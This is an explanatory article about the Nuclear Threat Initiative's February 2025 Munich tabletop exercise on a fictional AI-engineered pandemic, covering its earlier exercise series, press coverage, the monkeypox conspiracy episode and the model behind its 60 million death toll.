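# The Munich Security Conference exercise on an AI-enabled biological attack

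## What was reported in November 2026 and what the study was

In February 2025, fourteen senior figures from security policy, biotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and public health met at the annual Munich Security Conference in Germany to discuss a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group had used AI to help engineer a virus, and 60 million people died. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation in Washington, wrote the scenario and hosted the discussion together with the conference. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on the scenario in November 2026.

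The November 2026 reporting was based on *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), which NTI had published in December 2025. It describes the exercise's plot, summarises the discussion under six findings and makes four recommendations. Of its four authors, Hayley Severance and Jaime Yassif work on biological policy at NTI, and Kevin O'Prey and Nikki Teran run consultancies. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded the work.

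The exercise was a discussion among fourteen people, and the authors wrote down what they took from it. It involved no laboratory work and no trials of AI systems, so "study" is a misleading word for it. The only calculation was a computer model of how the invented disease would spread, which specialists at the consultancy Deloitte built to provide case numbers and deaths for the scenario. Ankovia, the country where the outbreak begins, is also invented.

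The dates can also mislead. The fictional outbreak comes to light on 15 July 2026, and the story ends in August 2027. These dates were all in the future when the participants met, 21 months before the newspaper report. By November 2026 some had passed, so a reader could mistake the opening of the story for recent news. When the participants spoke of what AI could do now or would soon do, they meant the tools of early 2025 and their likely successors.

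### The two hosts

NTI works on nuclear, biological and emerging technological threats. Its biological programme, NTI | bio, prepared the exercise. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, heads NTI and co-chaired the session in Munich. NTI also campaigns for the policies it favours, which is relevant when reading its publications. The December 2025 report recommends an international platform on the safe use of AI in biology and suggests that governments give more support to the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI | bio set up.

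The Munich Security Conference brings together heads of government, ministers, military officers and company executives every February. They debate and conduct diplomacy on the sidelines, but the conference cannot make binding decisions. Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador who presides over the council of the conference's foundation, was the other co-chair. The setting lends the exercise some prestige, but the governments that send delegations to Munich did not adopt its conclusions. Severance and colleagues include the standard disclaimer that the views in their report are not necessarily those of NTI's board or of the institutions involved.

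The 2025 session was the fifth exercise that NTI and the conference had run together. It is easy to confuse with "Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics," a February 2024 simulation. FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran that simulation with the conference and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development (FP Analytics, 2024). Concern about AI and dangerous new pathogens also prompted the 2024 simulation, but it was separate from NTI's series.

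### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants respond to a fictional crisis. Armies, hospitals and emergency services have long used these exercises because they are cheap and require people to say what they would do, and on whose authority, before a real crisis. The organisers write the scenario in advance and reveal it in stages, called moves. After each move, the participants discuss the new situation, usually using a set of questions.

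The Munich exercise had three moves, with professionally made videos, including fictional news reports, telling the story. In the first move, participants discussed the AI tools in the plot and the lack of safeguards on them. In the second, they discussed the risks and benefits specific to such tools. In the third, they played members of a fictional international commission of inquiry into the origins of the virus. They then worked through a prepared list of possible safeguards. They considered how effective and feasible each one would be and how likely it was to hold back useful science, then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further.

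Exercises like this are good at revealing disagreements and gaps. FP Analytics describes its simulations as a way to foster dialogue and look for solutions, which is a fair description of this kind of exercise. A counter-terrorism adviser, a military microbiologist and the head of a biotechnology company seldom have to answer the same question about the same facts. When they do, it becomes clearer which proposals they can all accept and which divide them. In Munich, for example, participants disagreed sharply about punishing misuse through international sanctions, but nobody argued for waiting to see how the risk developed.

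An exercise in this format cannot show whether the attack would work. The attackers succeed because the writers decided they would, and the number of deaths follows from the figures put into the model. Severance and colleagues are a little loose on this point when they report that the participants thought the exercise had "demonstrated" that existing and emerging tools offer a technically feasible route to new pandemic pathogens. A discussion can only provide the participants' opinions on that. Some of them were well placed to judge. James Diggans works on biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, an American company that makes DNA to order, and Colonel Roman Woelfel directs the German armed forces' institute of microbiology. Others came from diplomacy, counter-terrorism and business, and could judge the politics of the scenario better than its biology.

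Severance and colleagues attribute views to "several participants" or "one participant", without names and mostly without counts, so readers cannot tell who held which view or whether the biologists and diplomats agreed. The choice of participants also affected the findings. One of the fourteen, Joan Rohlfing, was a former president of NTI, and two worked for Twist Bioscience, whose business depends in part on the rules for selling synthetic DNA. None of the fourteen came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the best-known developers of the systems under discussion. These choices are normal for an event of this kind and do not make the conclusions wrong, but they are a reason to treat the findings as the considered view of one well-informed group and to look elsewhere for evidence about the technology. The four recommendations are even less representative of the group, since Severance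 and colleagues state that these are their own and may not reflect what the participants think.

### The attackers and their tools

In the scenario, a fictional terrorist group called KILL-9 uses AI to make a virus. The group has plenty of money, and its members include trained microbiologists and virologists. The participants broadly agreed that, as of early 2025, only technically sophisticated people could have done what the group does, although they expected this to change. The scenario is therefore mainly about what AI might add to the abilities of experts. The exercise produced opinions about how much AI might help a novice, but it did not test this.

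Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are general AI systems trained mainly on text. They can explain, summarise, plan and write computer code across almost any subject. The most important tools in the scenario are biological design tools, which learn from biological data such as protein sequences and structures and produce predictions or designs rather than conversation. The best-known tool of a related kind is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein and for which two Google DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers use such programs every day to look for drugs and to understand disease.

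NTI uses the term AIxBio for any capability that combines AI with the life sciences. Severance and colleagues include language models, biological design tools, and the use of AI to automate laboratory work. The term can obscure a difference between the first two that matters for policy. A company that offers a chatbot can see who is using it and can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Many biological design tools come from university groups with a tradition of publishing their software for anyone to download, and the participants saw that tradition as an obstacle to controlling access. Severance and colleagues expected developers to connect the two kinds of system before long, so that people without specialist training could operate a design tool by describing what they want in ordinary language.

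Almost everything in the field is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help to create a weapon. In NTI's scenario, AI helps the attackers and later speeds up the work on a vaccine. A simple ban appealed to hardly anyone in Munich because, in many cases, making software useless to terrorists would also make it useless to vaccine developers.

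### The barriers that already exist

Turning a computer design into a virus requires physical materials, equipment and practical skill, and several participants stressed that AI does little to remove those obstacles. Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order, and one existing safeguard is DNA synthesis screening, in which manufacturers check who is buying and what they have ordered. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promotes common voluntary standards for these checks. Several participants held the consortium up as a model for the makers of biological design tools, saying that companies had acted without waiting for a law, partly out of conscience and partly to limit their legal exposure and influence future regulation.

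The main agreement between states is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no verification system and no inspectorate like the one for the chemical weapons treaty. It also binds governments, and applies to a group like KILL-9 only through national laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups, but it also leaves enforcement to those states. In their foreword to the report, Moniz and Ischinger write that institutions like the Convention lack the capabilities and agility to deal with AI. The participants largely agreed, though they had little interest in replacing the Convention with a new treaty.

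### Earlier press coverage

On 3 December 2025, before The Telegraph took up the story, the broadcaster Euronews published Galvin (2025), *Extremists could use AI to make bioweapons capable of sparking future pandemics*. The article is mostly careful. Galvin called the scenario hypothetical, named both hosts, gave the month of the meeting and presented the 60 million deaths as part of the fiction. She also reported the participants' concern that safeguards could unduly constrain science.

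The article is less clear about likelihood. Galvin wrote that the group considered the scenario "entirely plausible in the coming years" and that existing and emerging tools made such a pathogen technically possible. Both statements have a basis in the report. But several participants had described the scenario as the type of event that security professionals worry about despite its "assumed low probability". The article omits that phrase, the point about sophisticated attackers, and the argument that physical obstacles remain. A reader could easily conclude that the experts had called such an attack likely, although Severance and colleagues gave no numerical estimate of its probability.

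NTI's own publicity has the same gap. O'Prey and Teran's web summary of *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* gives as the key takeaway that harmful use of these capabilities is "a plausible near-term risk" and that the time for action is now. The words about low probability appear only in the body of the report, in the discussion of the first finding, so a journalist working from the summary would not have seen them. There was at least one chance to ask about this, at an online event announced on NTI's *Report Launch* page, where three of the participants (Diggans, Elizabeth Cameron of Brown University and Brian Tse of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI) were to discuss the exercise with Severance and Yassif.

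## Earlier pandemic exercises at Munich, 2019 to 2024

Before the 2025 session, NTI ran four exercises with the Munich Security Conference, one a year from 2019 to 2022. Each used a scenario in which people had caused a pandemic, by attack or by accident, to examine whether international institutions could cope. None of the four scenarios involved AI, which NTI first included in its work at Munich in 2024. By then, one of the earlier scenarios had become the subject of a conspiracy theory.

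### 2019: who would be in charge

The first exercise took place on 14 February 2019, the day before that year's conference began. NTI's partners were a global health centre at Georgetown University and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The 2019 report describes the conference mainly as the occasion for the meeting, but NTI later counted the exercise as the first in its joint series with the conference.

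*A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes a deliberate attack on Vestia, an invented country with ongoing civil unrest. A terrorist group claims responsibility, and intelligence reports link it to a possible state sponsor. The published scenario gives no worldwide death toll.

The main gap was in coordination. All 18 participants agreed that the World Health Organization (WHO) would probably lead the medical response but was poorly suited to running the rest, such as relief work in a conflict zone and the hunt for the attackers. Some wanted the United Nations to name a permanent coordinator in advance, partly because a visible one might deter an attack. Others preferred to choose a coordinator to suit the crisis, and warned that one with operational powers would confuse agencies that already had their own roles.

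Participants from public health and humanitarian work generally thought finding the culprits should come second to treating the sick, while those from security thought it vital for preventing another attack. The organisers favoured a permanent UN coordinator.

### 2020: an outbreak that nobody could investigate

NTI held the second exercise in mid-February 2020, shortly after WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency. The timing was accidental, as NTI had designed the scenario in the autumn of 2019 and held a day-long version in Washington that December.

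In the story, a new virus spreads from the fictional country of Aplea. Scientists conclude that someone made it in a laboratory, but they do not determine who or why. Aplea says the suspected laboratory does defensive work, but it turns out to be a secret weapons facility that released the virus by accident. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) puts the final toll at more than two billion cases and more than 50 million deaths.

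The participants found that no institution was responsible for investigating an outbreak of uncertain origin. WHO investigates natural outbreaks, and a separate mechanism under the UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological attack. The organisers proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a standing arrangement for sending an international team to establish where an outbreak came from.

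The 2020 discussion also dealt more with prevention than the first one had. Several participants from companies were surprised by how little international oversight there was of commercial DNA synthesis and dual-use research. According to the report, no government then required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Trust between states was also weak. 54 percent of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had not submitted the expected report on their biological research and defence activities in the previous three years. Several participants suggested following the example of nuclear inspections, where a group of willing countries had accepted stricter checks from 1997 onwards and then pressed others to join. This approach would avoid waiting for every member of the Convention to agree.

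### 2021 and 2022: early warning, then sabotage

Covid-19 pushed the next two exercises online, and Moniz and Ischinger chaired both. On 17 March 2021, 19 participants, including the heads of the Chinese and African disease control agencies, considered a terrorist attack on the fictional country of Brinia using monkeypox, now usually called mpox. The terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory with weak oversight. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) puts the scenario's toll at 3.2 billion cases and 271 million deaths over about 18 months.

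The main gap this time was in warning and early action. At the start of the scenario, Brinia has 1,421 cases and four deaths, and no international alert has gone out. Some fictional governments quickly shut down large gatherings while others wait, with very different results. Yassif and colleagues recommended a graded WHO alert system and national plans with "triggers", conditions agreed in advance that would set off a response. Waiting for deaths to mount would mean acting on old information, because people die some time after the disease has spread.

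The fourth exercise, on 17 February 2022, involved a deliberate attack of unknown origin. In the scenario, a state attacks a rival's cattle to cause economic damage, the disease spreads to people, and the attacker hacks into health databases to hide what it did. NTI gives the scenario's toll as 2.2 billion cases and 120 million deaths over 20 months. Its summary gives the number of participants as 22, although NTI (2022) announced 19 at the time. The participants again raised the gap identified in 2020, the lack of a good way to assess outbreaks of unknown origin. They also raised weak cybersecurity and the neglect of intelligence work on biological threats.

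The tolls went from 50 million to 271 million and then to 120 million because the exercises used different scenarios and modelling assumptions, so the changes don't show whether the danger was rising or falling. One assumption in the 2020 model, for example, was that governments would rely mainly on isolating the sick until a vaccine arrived.

The repeated findings also carry less weight than four separate inquiries would, because the exercises involved many of the same people. Kevin O'Prey, a co-author of the 2025 report, facilitated the first three. Elizabeth Cameron helped organise the first two while at NTI, took part in the third as a White House official, and returned as a participant in 2025. Open Philanthropy helped pay for at least the first three.

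### How the monkeypox scenario became a "plan"

In the 2021 scenario, the terrorists attack on 15 May 2022. In early May 2022, countries where monkeypox does not normally circulate began to report real cases. NTI's report on the exercise had been public since November 2021, and on 19 May links to it began to spread rapidly on Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Telegram and 4chan. Cohen and Decker (2022), in *'The Next Pandemic'*, counted more than 30,000 shares by 23 May. The Russian state outlet RT also shared it, and a programme about the exercise by the American broadcaster Glenn Beck drew more than 120,000 views on YouTube.

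Some posts presented the report as proof that international organisations and the Gates Foundation had planned the outbreak in order to push vaccines. Others just pointed out the coincidence and left readers to draw that conclusion. The claims were right that the report was real, that it contained the date, and that a senior Gates Foundation executive had taken part in the exercise. Cohen and Decker found that the most successful stories of this kind start from a real event or a selected fact. They saw the same pattern with Event 201, an October 2019 exercise about a fictional coronavirus, which conspiracy theorists cited as evidence that Covid-19 had been planned.

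NTI answered before the end of May. It called the resemblance "purely a coincidence" and said it had chosen monkeypox from several options offered by its expert advisers. It wanted a disease unlike Covid-19, so that participants would discuss problems that Covid-19 had not already exposed. Monkeypox was also a known risk. Nigeria had had an outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States had found cases in 2021. NTI said it had seen no compelling evidence that the virus in the real outbreak had been engineered, and that it did not expect a toll like the one in the exercise.

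This explains the choice of disease better than the choice of date. NTI did not explain the date, but it probably followed from NTI's tendency to set its stories in the near future, so that participants can respond with the institutions they know. The 2020 story opened about six months after the meeting, the 2021 story 14 months after and the 2025 story 17 months after. An organisation that keeps setting outbreaks in the near future, sometimes of diseases already spreading somewhere, has a fair chance of eventually matching a real one.

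The scenario was badly wrong as a forecast. It had 70 million cases and 1.3 million deaths by January 2023. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn't mean outbreak was planned* (2022) cited WHO figures from August 2022 of 27,814 confirmed cases and 11 deaths. There is even less reason to read the scenario as a plan. The report describes a discussion of how to stop such an attack, and the matching dates are not evidence that anyone at the meeting intended or prepared one. Full Fact found nothing to connect the exercise with the outbreak.

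NTI had, however, used similar language itself. In his foreword to the 2020 report, Moniz wrote that the fictional disease had swept the globe "in a way eerily similar to COVID-19" and had foreshadowed its effects. He meant this as a reason to take the findings seriously. Two years later the *New York Post* called the monkeypox exercise "eerily" similar to the real outbreak, as the fact-checkers at Logically Facts noted, and people who believed in a plot shared the article widely. NTI could not easily treat one chance resemblance as a sign of foresight and then ask the public to ignore another. Despite this episode, it used exact dates again in the 2025 scenario.

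### What came of the recommendations

As in 2025, the recommendations after each exercise were the organisers' own. The proposals that NTI could carry out with willing partners have made the most progress.

The clearest result is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The 2020 report called for a new international body to reduce the risks of advances in biotechnology, and the 2021 report repeated the call. NTI launched IBBIS at an event alongside the Munich conference on 15 February 2024 (NTI, 2024). IBBIS is an independent organisation with headquarters in Geneva, and its first director was Piers Millett. Its first product was the Common Mechanism, software for DNA synthesis screening. In December 2025, IBBIS published a map of DNA suppliers and the rules they work under, with data on more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries, according to the biosecurity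 newsletter Pandora Report (2025).

By Moniz's account, NTI and the World Economic Forum had already called for a common screening mechanism and described the possible new body at Davos in January 2020, a month before the second exercise. NTI traces IBBIS to one of its own earlier programmes, so the idea did not come from the exercises. The exercises did present the proposal to people who could help advance it. Jeremy Farrar, for instance, took part in 2019 and 2021 as director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research funder. By 2024 he was WHO's chief scientist, and NTI listed him among the speakers at the IBBIS launch.

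IBBIS can persuade companies and give them tools, but it cannot compel them. Philanthropic donors paid its initial costs. Its field has few government rules. NTI cites a finding from the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helps to produce, that 94 percent of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research.

A second recommendation from 2020 was that research funders should require the scientists they fund to consider how others might misuse their work. In June 2024, NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) launched the Bio Funders Compact, which builds such checks into funding decisions. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) names two other funds as founding signatories. CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, had taken part in the 2020 exercise.

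Proposals that depend on governments have moved more slowly. NTI recommended the Joint Assessment Mechanism after the 2020, 2021 and 2022 exercises, and later published a working paper that would place it in the office of the UN Secretary-General. Korol still describes it as a proposal in *Identifying Outbreak Origins*, an article for NTI. She retells the 2022 scenario with the mechanism in place, and investigators find the secret laboratory and vaccine developers can start sooner. The retelling explains the idea well, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism would work, because Korol decides what the investigators find and whether the guilty state lets them in.

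Participants in 2019 disagreed over a proposal for a permanent UN coordinator. The proposal appeared again in the 2020 recommendations, and in 2022 NTI called for it under the name "Response Coordination Unit".

### AI enters the programme in 2024

After February 2022, NTI held no further exercise with the conference for three years. When it launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, NTI said that the growing use of AI in biotechnology was adding to the risks of accident and misuse. It had scheduled a panel discussion called "The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences" for the following afternoon, as an official side event of the conference.

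The event was a roundtable with no fictional crisis. NTI (2024) planned for it to cover what AI could already do in biology, what that meant for international security, and how governments and others might govern the technology. The announced speakers were Yassif of NTI, Diggans of Twist Bioscience, the science policy consultant Sarah Carter, and Michael Sellitto, who led work on geopolitics and security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

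The earlier exercises had covered how to control risky laboratory research and the sale of DNA. The roundtable also covered the software that researchers use to design biological materials, which meant NTI would need the cooperation of a new group of companies. The February 2025 exercise, a year later, covered all three subjects again.

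## The February 2025 exercise and its fictional pandemic

NTI held its fifth exercise with the Munich Security Conference on Thursday, 13 February 2025. NTI had announced it as an official side event for invited participants. The conference ran from 14 to 16 February, according to Digital Watch's *Munich Security Conference 2025*. The Munich Security Conference's *Media Analysis* (2025) counts more than 220 side events that year and 56 heads of state and government, none of whom took part in NTI's exercise.

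The co-chairs, Ernest Moniz and Wolfgang Ischinger, already worked together on nuclear policy. Two days after the exercise, they were due to host a lunch on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Moniz was then chief executive of NTI, a post Christine Wormuth held by February 2026.

Severance and colleagues write that neither the exercise nor the report would have been possible without Open Philanthropy's support, but they do not give the amount. Jaime Yassif, one of the four authors, used to run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, where she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants. Her biography in the report mentions this role, and such moves are common in a field with few large donors. Given this connection, the funder and the organisers probably agreed from the start that engineered pandemics deserved more attention.

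### Who took part

The fourteen participants, not counting the co-chairs, came from several fields. The grouping below is approximate because some work in more than one.

| Main field | Participants |
|---|---|
| Security and foreign policy | Graham Allison (Harvard University), Daniel Poneman (Atlantic Council), Xiao Qian (Tsinghua University), Joan Rohlfing (NTI), Juan Zarate (Center for Strategic and International Studies) |
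| Biosecurity and public health | Elizabeth Cameron (Brown University), Gerald Epstein (RAND), Jane Halton (CEPI), Roman Woelfel (German armed forces) |
| Biotechnology | James Diggans and Emily LeProust (Twist Bioscience) |
| Artificial intelligence | Bryan Rich (Accenture), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| Other business | Callam Fletcher (Asia Leader Series) |

Moniz and Ischinger describe the group as leaders from government, industry, academia and think tanks. Government had the smallest share, with Woelfel the only participant whose listed position is in a government body, although others had held public office earlier. The participants list includes no developer of biological design tools, the software at the centre of the discussion.

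Two of the fourteen participants were from Twist Bioscience, one of them its chief executive, LeProust. They knew from experience how a company checks its customers and orders, which few of the others could have known. They may have been among the unnamed participants who praised DNA manufacturers as a model of self-regulation.

Rohlfing was still NTI's president at the time of the exercise, although the December 2025 report lists her as its former president. NTI billed her as its president and chief operating officer for another event the following day. The host organisation's two most senior executives were therefore both in the discussion, Moniz as co-chair and Rohlfing as a participant.

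Xiao and Tse both work for Chinese organisations. Their participation is useful in a discussion of international rules because China and the United States lead in AI, but they attended as individuals and did not speak for the Chinese government. None of the fourteen came from an African or Latin American institution, although in the scenario poorer countries have the worst equipment shortages.

### What a group of fourteen can establish

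If nobody in a group this experienced can name an institution responsible for a problem, there may well be none, since one person who knew of one could correct the others. Similarly, a single participant who has run a screening programme can explain why a proposal would fail, whether or not the rest agree.

The group is much less useful as a measure of expert opinion. NTI chose whom to invite, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI and pandemics probably take the danger more seriously than most of their colleagues. Their agreement on the need for early action is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in a broad survey. The group is also so small that if participants vote on a proposal, one person changing their mind moves the result by seven percentage points, and the two Twist employees together can move it by 14.

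### The story in three moves

Each of the three moves had its own date and discussion topic. The case and death figures are precise because they come from the computer model.

| Move | Fictional date | Total cases | Total deaths | Subject of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus, biological design tools and the lack of safeguards on them |
| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The particular risks and benefits of such tools |
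| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | What to do about future risks |

The scenario opens with an unusual outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia that has already spread to 12 other countries. Scientists see signs that the virus was engineered, and the authorities suspect a deliberate release but are still investigating. Doctors have no effective vaccine or treatment, and some countries are running short of ventilators.

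Four weeks later, deaths have risen almost twelvefold. WHO has declared a pandemic emergency, health systems around the world are at breaking point, and poorer countries are severely short of ventilators. Investigators have identified the attackers as KILL-9, an Ankovian extremist group, and confirmed that it misused AI tools to engineer a respiratory virus. At this point the organisers asked what makes AI tools different from other dual-use technology, and how such tools might change what governments and armed groups can do and want to do.

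In the 2025 scenario, the investigation establishes who made the virus within a month of the opening date, whereas in NTI's 2020 scenario scientists never found out. This left the participants free to discuss prevention, but it also removed a problem that governments would probably face in a real attack. They might have to decide on sanctions or military action while the culprit was still in doubt.

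The scenario then jumps forward a year. By 14 August 2027 more than 850 million people have caught the disease and more than 60 million have died. Countries have begun to distribute an effective vaccine, but the death toll is still rising.

More than 99.9 percent of the deaths occur during the year the story skips. The participants therefore never had to decide when to close schools, how to share ventilators between countries or whom to vaccinate first. The organisers had fixed the case numbers in advance, so nothing the participants said could change the death toll. NTI had built the 2021 exercise, by contrast, around the results of acting early or late. The 2025 exercise was about preventing such an attack, and it provides little evidence on how well governments would cope with one.

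### The commission of inquiry

In the last move, the participants sat as the commission of inquiry into the origins of the virus. Investigators in the story had found the culprits a year earlier, and the commission's job was instead to recommend ways to prevent future misuse of biological design tools and AIxBio capabilities in general.

The organisers gave the commission a list of six kinds of measure. Three were technical:

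- limits on the data that developers can use to train biological models
- screening built into the design tools themselves
- managed access, under which only users with a checked identity and purpose can use the most powerful tools

The other three were penalties for misuse, rewards for good practice, and voluntary norms such as codes of conduct. The commission favoured managed access most strongly.

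A prepared list makes it easier to compare options in a short meeting. It also gives the organisers considerable influence over the result, because participants tend to spend their time on the proposals in front of them. The participants raised other ideas, such as monitoring financial transactions for signs of a weapons programme, but the December 2025 report contains no comparable ratings for these.

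The role participants played may also have affected their answers. A commission that meets after 60 million deaths is under pressure to recommend something. People asked the same questions in an ordinary year, with budgets to balance and companies lobbying against new rules, might be more cautious. The organisers partly corrected for this by telling participants to consider feasibility and the effect on useful science.

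### How AI helps in the story

By the second move, scientists have started work on a vaccine, and AI tools are speeding it up. One of the fictional news videos shows this work.

Even so, vaccine distribution begins only about 13 months after the opening date. The fictional developers take longer than those in the real Covid-19 pandemic, despite having better AI. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

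Severance and colleagues do not say how much time AI saves in the story or what causes the remaining delay. Elsewhere in the report, they are much more optimistic, writing that AI could reduce the time needed to develop vaccines and treatments "from months to days or weeks". A long delay is still possible because developers must test a vaccine and manufacture it in huge quantities, as well as design it. But the writers chose the timetable for the story, and it is not a forecast of what AI could do for vaccine development.

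The delay is also much longer than the goal of CEPI, the vaccine coalition that Halton chairs. Its "100 Days Mission" aims to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of a dangerous virus emerging. Counting from the opening date of NTI's scenario, the 100 days would have ended in late October 2026, almost ten months before distribution begins in the story.

### The separate simulation by CEPI and Foreign Policy

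Like NTI's exercise, the 2024 simulation by CEPI and *Foreign Policy*'s research arm took place in February and involved a fictional terrorist group that used AI to make a virus. In both, AI also helped to produce the vaccine.

The simulation took place in mid-February 2024, though the organisers' public accounts do not give the exact day. The Brown Pandemic Center's press release *Munich Security Conference* (2024), dated 16 February, said that the simulation would run "this week" as a closed session. That year's conference lasted from 16 to 18 February, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Agenda and Recordings*. The Brown Pandemic Center, which helped to design the simulation, called it "Biosecuring Against 'Smart' Pandemics", while the published report calls it "Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics". CEPI's biosecurity team describes the event in *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the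 Munich Security Conference* as the start of CEPI's first formal partnership with the conference.

The fictional dates add to the confusion. *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (FP Analytics, 2024) describes two moves, set in December 2025 and July 2026, and NTI's outbreak also comes to light in July 2026. The death toll is a more reliable way to tell the exercises apart. FP Analytics gives no worldwide total, so a report that mentions 60 million deaths is about NTI's exercise.

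The 24 participants in the 2024 simulation worked in pairs and played assigned roles, including WHO, the European Union, the African disease control agency and the governments of China, India and the United States. Severance and colleagues describe no assigned roles in the 2025 exercise before the commission of inquiry.

Role-playing in the 2024 simulation brought out conflicts of interest that hardly appear in the account of NTI's exercise. In the first move, the pairs playing poorer countries and their institutions concentrated on getting enough vaccines and protective equipment, while others tried to counter false claims that people could not trust vaccines made with AI. The terrorists claimed responsibility only in the second move, after a vaccine had eased the crisis. The pair playing the African agency then objected that the global south had suffered from the virus without having produced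 it or developed the technology used to make it.

The statements made in role show what two people thought an institution would say, so the "China" team's remarks, for example, are not evidence of Chinese policy. At the end, the organisers asked everyone to step out of their roles and give their own views.

The two groups of organisers and participants overlapped. Cameron advised on the 2024 simulation and took part in NTI's exercise a year later. Halton attended the 2024 conference for CEPI and was also one of NTI's fourteen participants. The two reports are therefore not entirely independent where they agree, for instance on the importance of screening DNA orders.

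CEPI, the Brown Pandemic Center and NTI came together again for a third event on 15 February 2025, two days after NTI's exercise. In partnership with *Foreign Policy*, they met with rising biosecurity leaders from the global south. The meeting produced a declaration calling for safety and security measures to be part of the 100 Days Mission and of biological research in general (Brown Pandemic Center, 2025). The meeting was about policy and had no connection to the story of KILL-9.

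## Where the figure of 60 million deaths comes from

The figure of 60,206,021 deaths comes from a computer model that two Deloitte specialists, Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles, built for the exercise. An appendix to the December 2025 report lists the model's assumptions. Some come from data on real outbreaks. The exercise's designers chose others, including how many infected people become severely ill and when a vaccine arrives, and the appendix gives the source for these as "Scenario".

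### How the model works

This kind of model, called a compartmental model, divides a population into groups and calculates how many people move between them over time. In the simplest version, everyone starts in the susceptible group. People who catch the disease move into the infected group, and later into either the recovered group or the dead group. The number of new infections depends on how many people are contagious and how many are still susceptible, so an epidemic grows quickly at first and slows as fewer susceptible people remain.

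Deloitte's version adds groups for people who are incubating the disease, severely ill, on a ventilator or vaccinated. It runs separately for each of WHO's six regions and starts after air passengers have carried the virus around the world. It does not model Ankovia separately.

The figure depends most on three assumptions: how easily the virus spreads, how often it causes severe illness, and how many people are already immune. The designers based the rate of spread on real outbreaks of a related natural virus. They chose the severity themselves, making the invented disease far more severe than the one the natural virus causes. They also assumed that nobody had any immunity and that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus.

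The equations contain no randomness, so the same assumptions always produce the same total, but this does not make that total accurate. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a more detailed model of the same family to estimate how many deaths vaccines had prevented. They fitted it to death data from 185 countries and territories, ran it with many plausible sets of values and reported a range of 19.1 to 20.4 million. Severance and colleagues publish one result with no range and do not show how the toll would change under different assumptions.

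### Why the death rate rises

Of the people counted as cases, 1.5 percent have died in the first move, 2.7 percent in the second and about 7 percent in the third. The model keeps the virus's severity constant, so the likely causes of the increase are the delay between infection and death and, later, the exhaustion of hospital care.

The delay matters most early on, when an epidemic is growing fast. Most of the people who have caught the disease by then caught it recently, and most of those who will die of it are still alive. Total cases rise more than sixfold in the four weeks between the first and second moves, so about 85 percent of the cases in the second move are less than four weeks old. Dividing deaths by cases at that point gives a misleadingly low death rate, a problem health authorities also face at the start of real epidemics.

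Limited hospital care probably explains much of the later rise. The model assumes that severely ill patients nearly always survive with a ventilator and always die without one. It allows about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, which is more than the total number of cases in the second move. Hospitals would have enough for everyone at that stage if they could share them perfectly, so the shortages in the story must be local. A year later, with 857 million cases, there are far too few ventilators anywhere.

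The percentages also depend on how cases are counted. The model's count includes everyone who has caught the virus, even people who never notice symptoms. Severance and colleagues describe the cases in the first move as "reported", but no real health authority could find them all. Official figures for the same outbreak would probably show fewer cases and a higher death rate.

For the same reason, the scenario's 857 million cases are not comparable with the official count for Covid-19. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) puts that count at more than 750 million confirmed cases, but it also estimates that faster vaccines alone could have prevented 1.44 billion infections. The true number of Covid-19 infections was therefore much higher than the official count. The fictional disease infects about 11 percent of the modelled population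 by the end of the story. It spreads less widely than Covid-19 but kills more people, because it kills a much larger share of those it infects.

### Hospitals and restrictions

The designers estimated the number of ventilators in each region from its number of intensive care beds. WHO's South-East Asian region has 26 percent of the modelled population but less than 8 percent of the ventilators, while the Americas have 13 percent of the population and about a third of the ventilators.

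Each patient in the model needs a ventilator for 28 days. Even if every machine were in constant use for the year between the second and third moves, the world could treat only about 8.6 million patients. Doubling the supply would therefore have prevented at most around 8 million of the 60 million deaths. More hospital equipment would help, but most of the deaths result from the number of people who fall severely ill.

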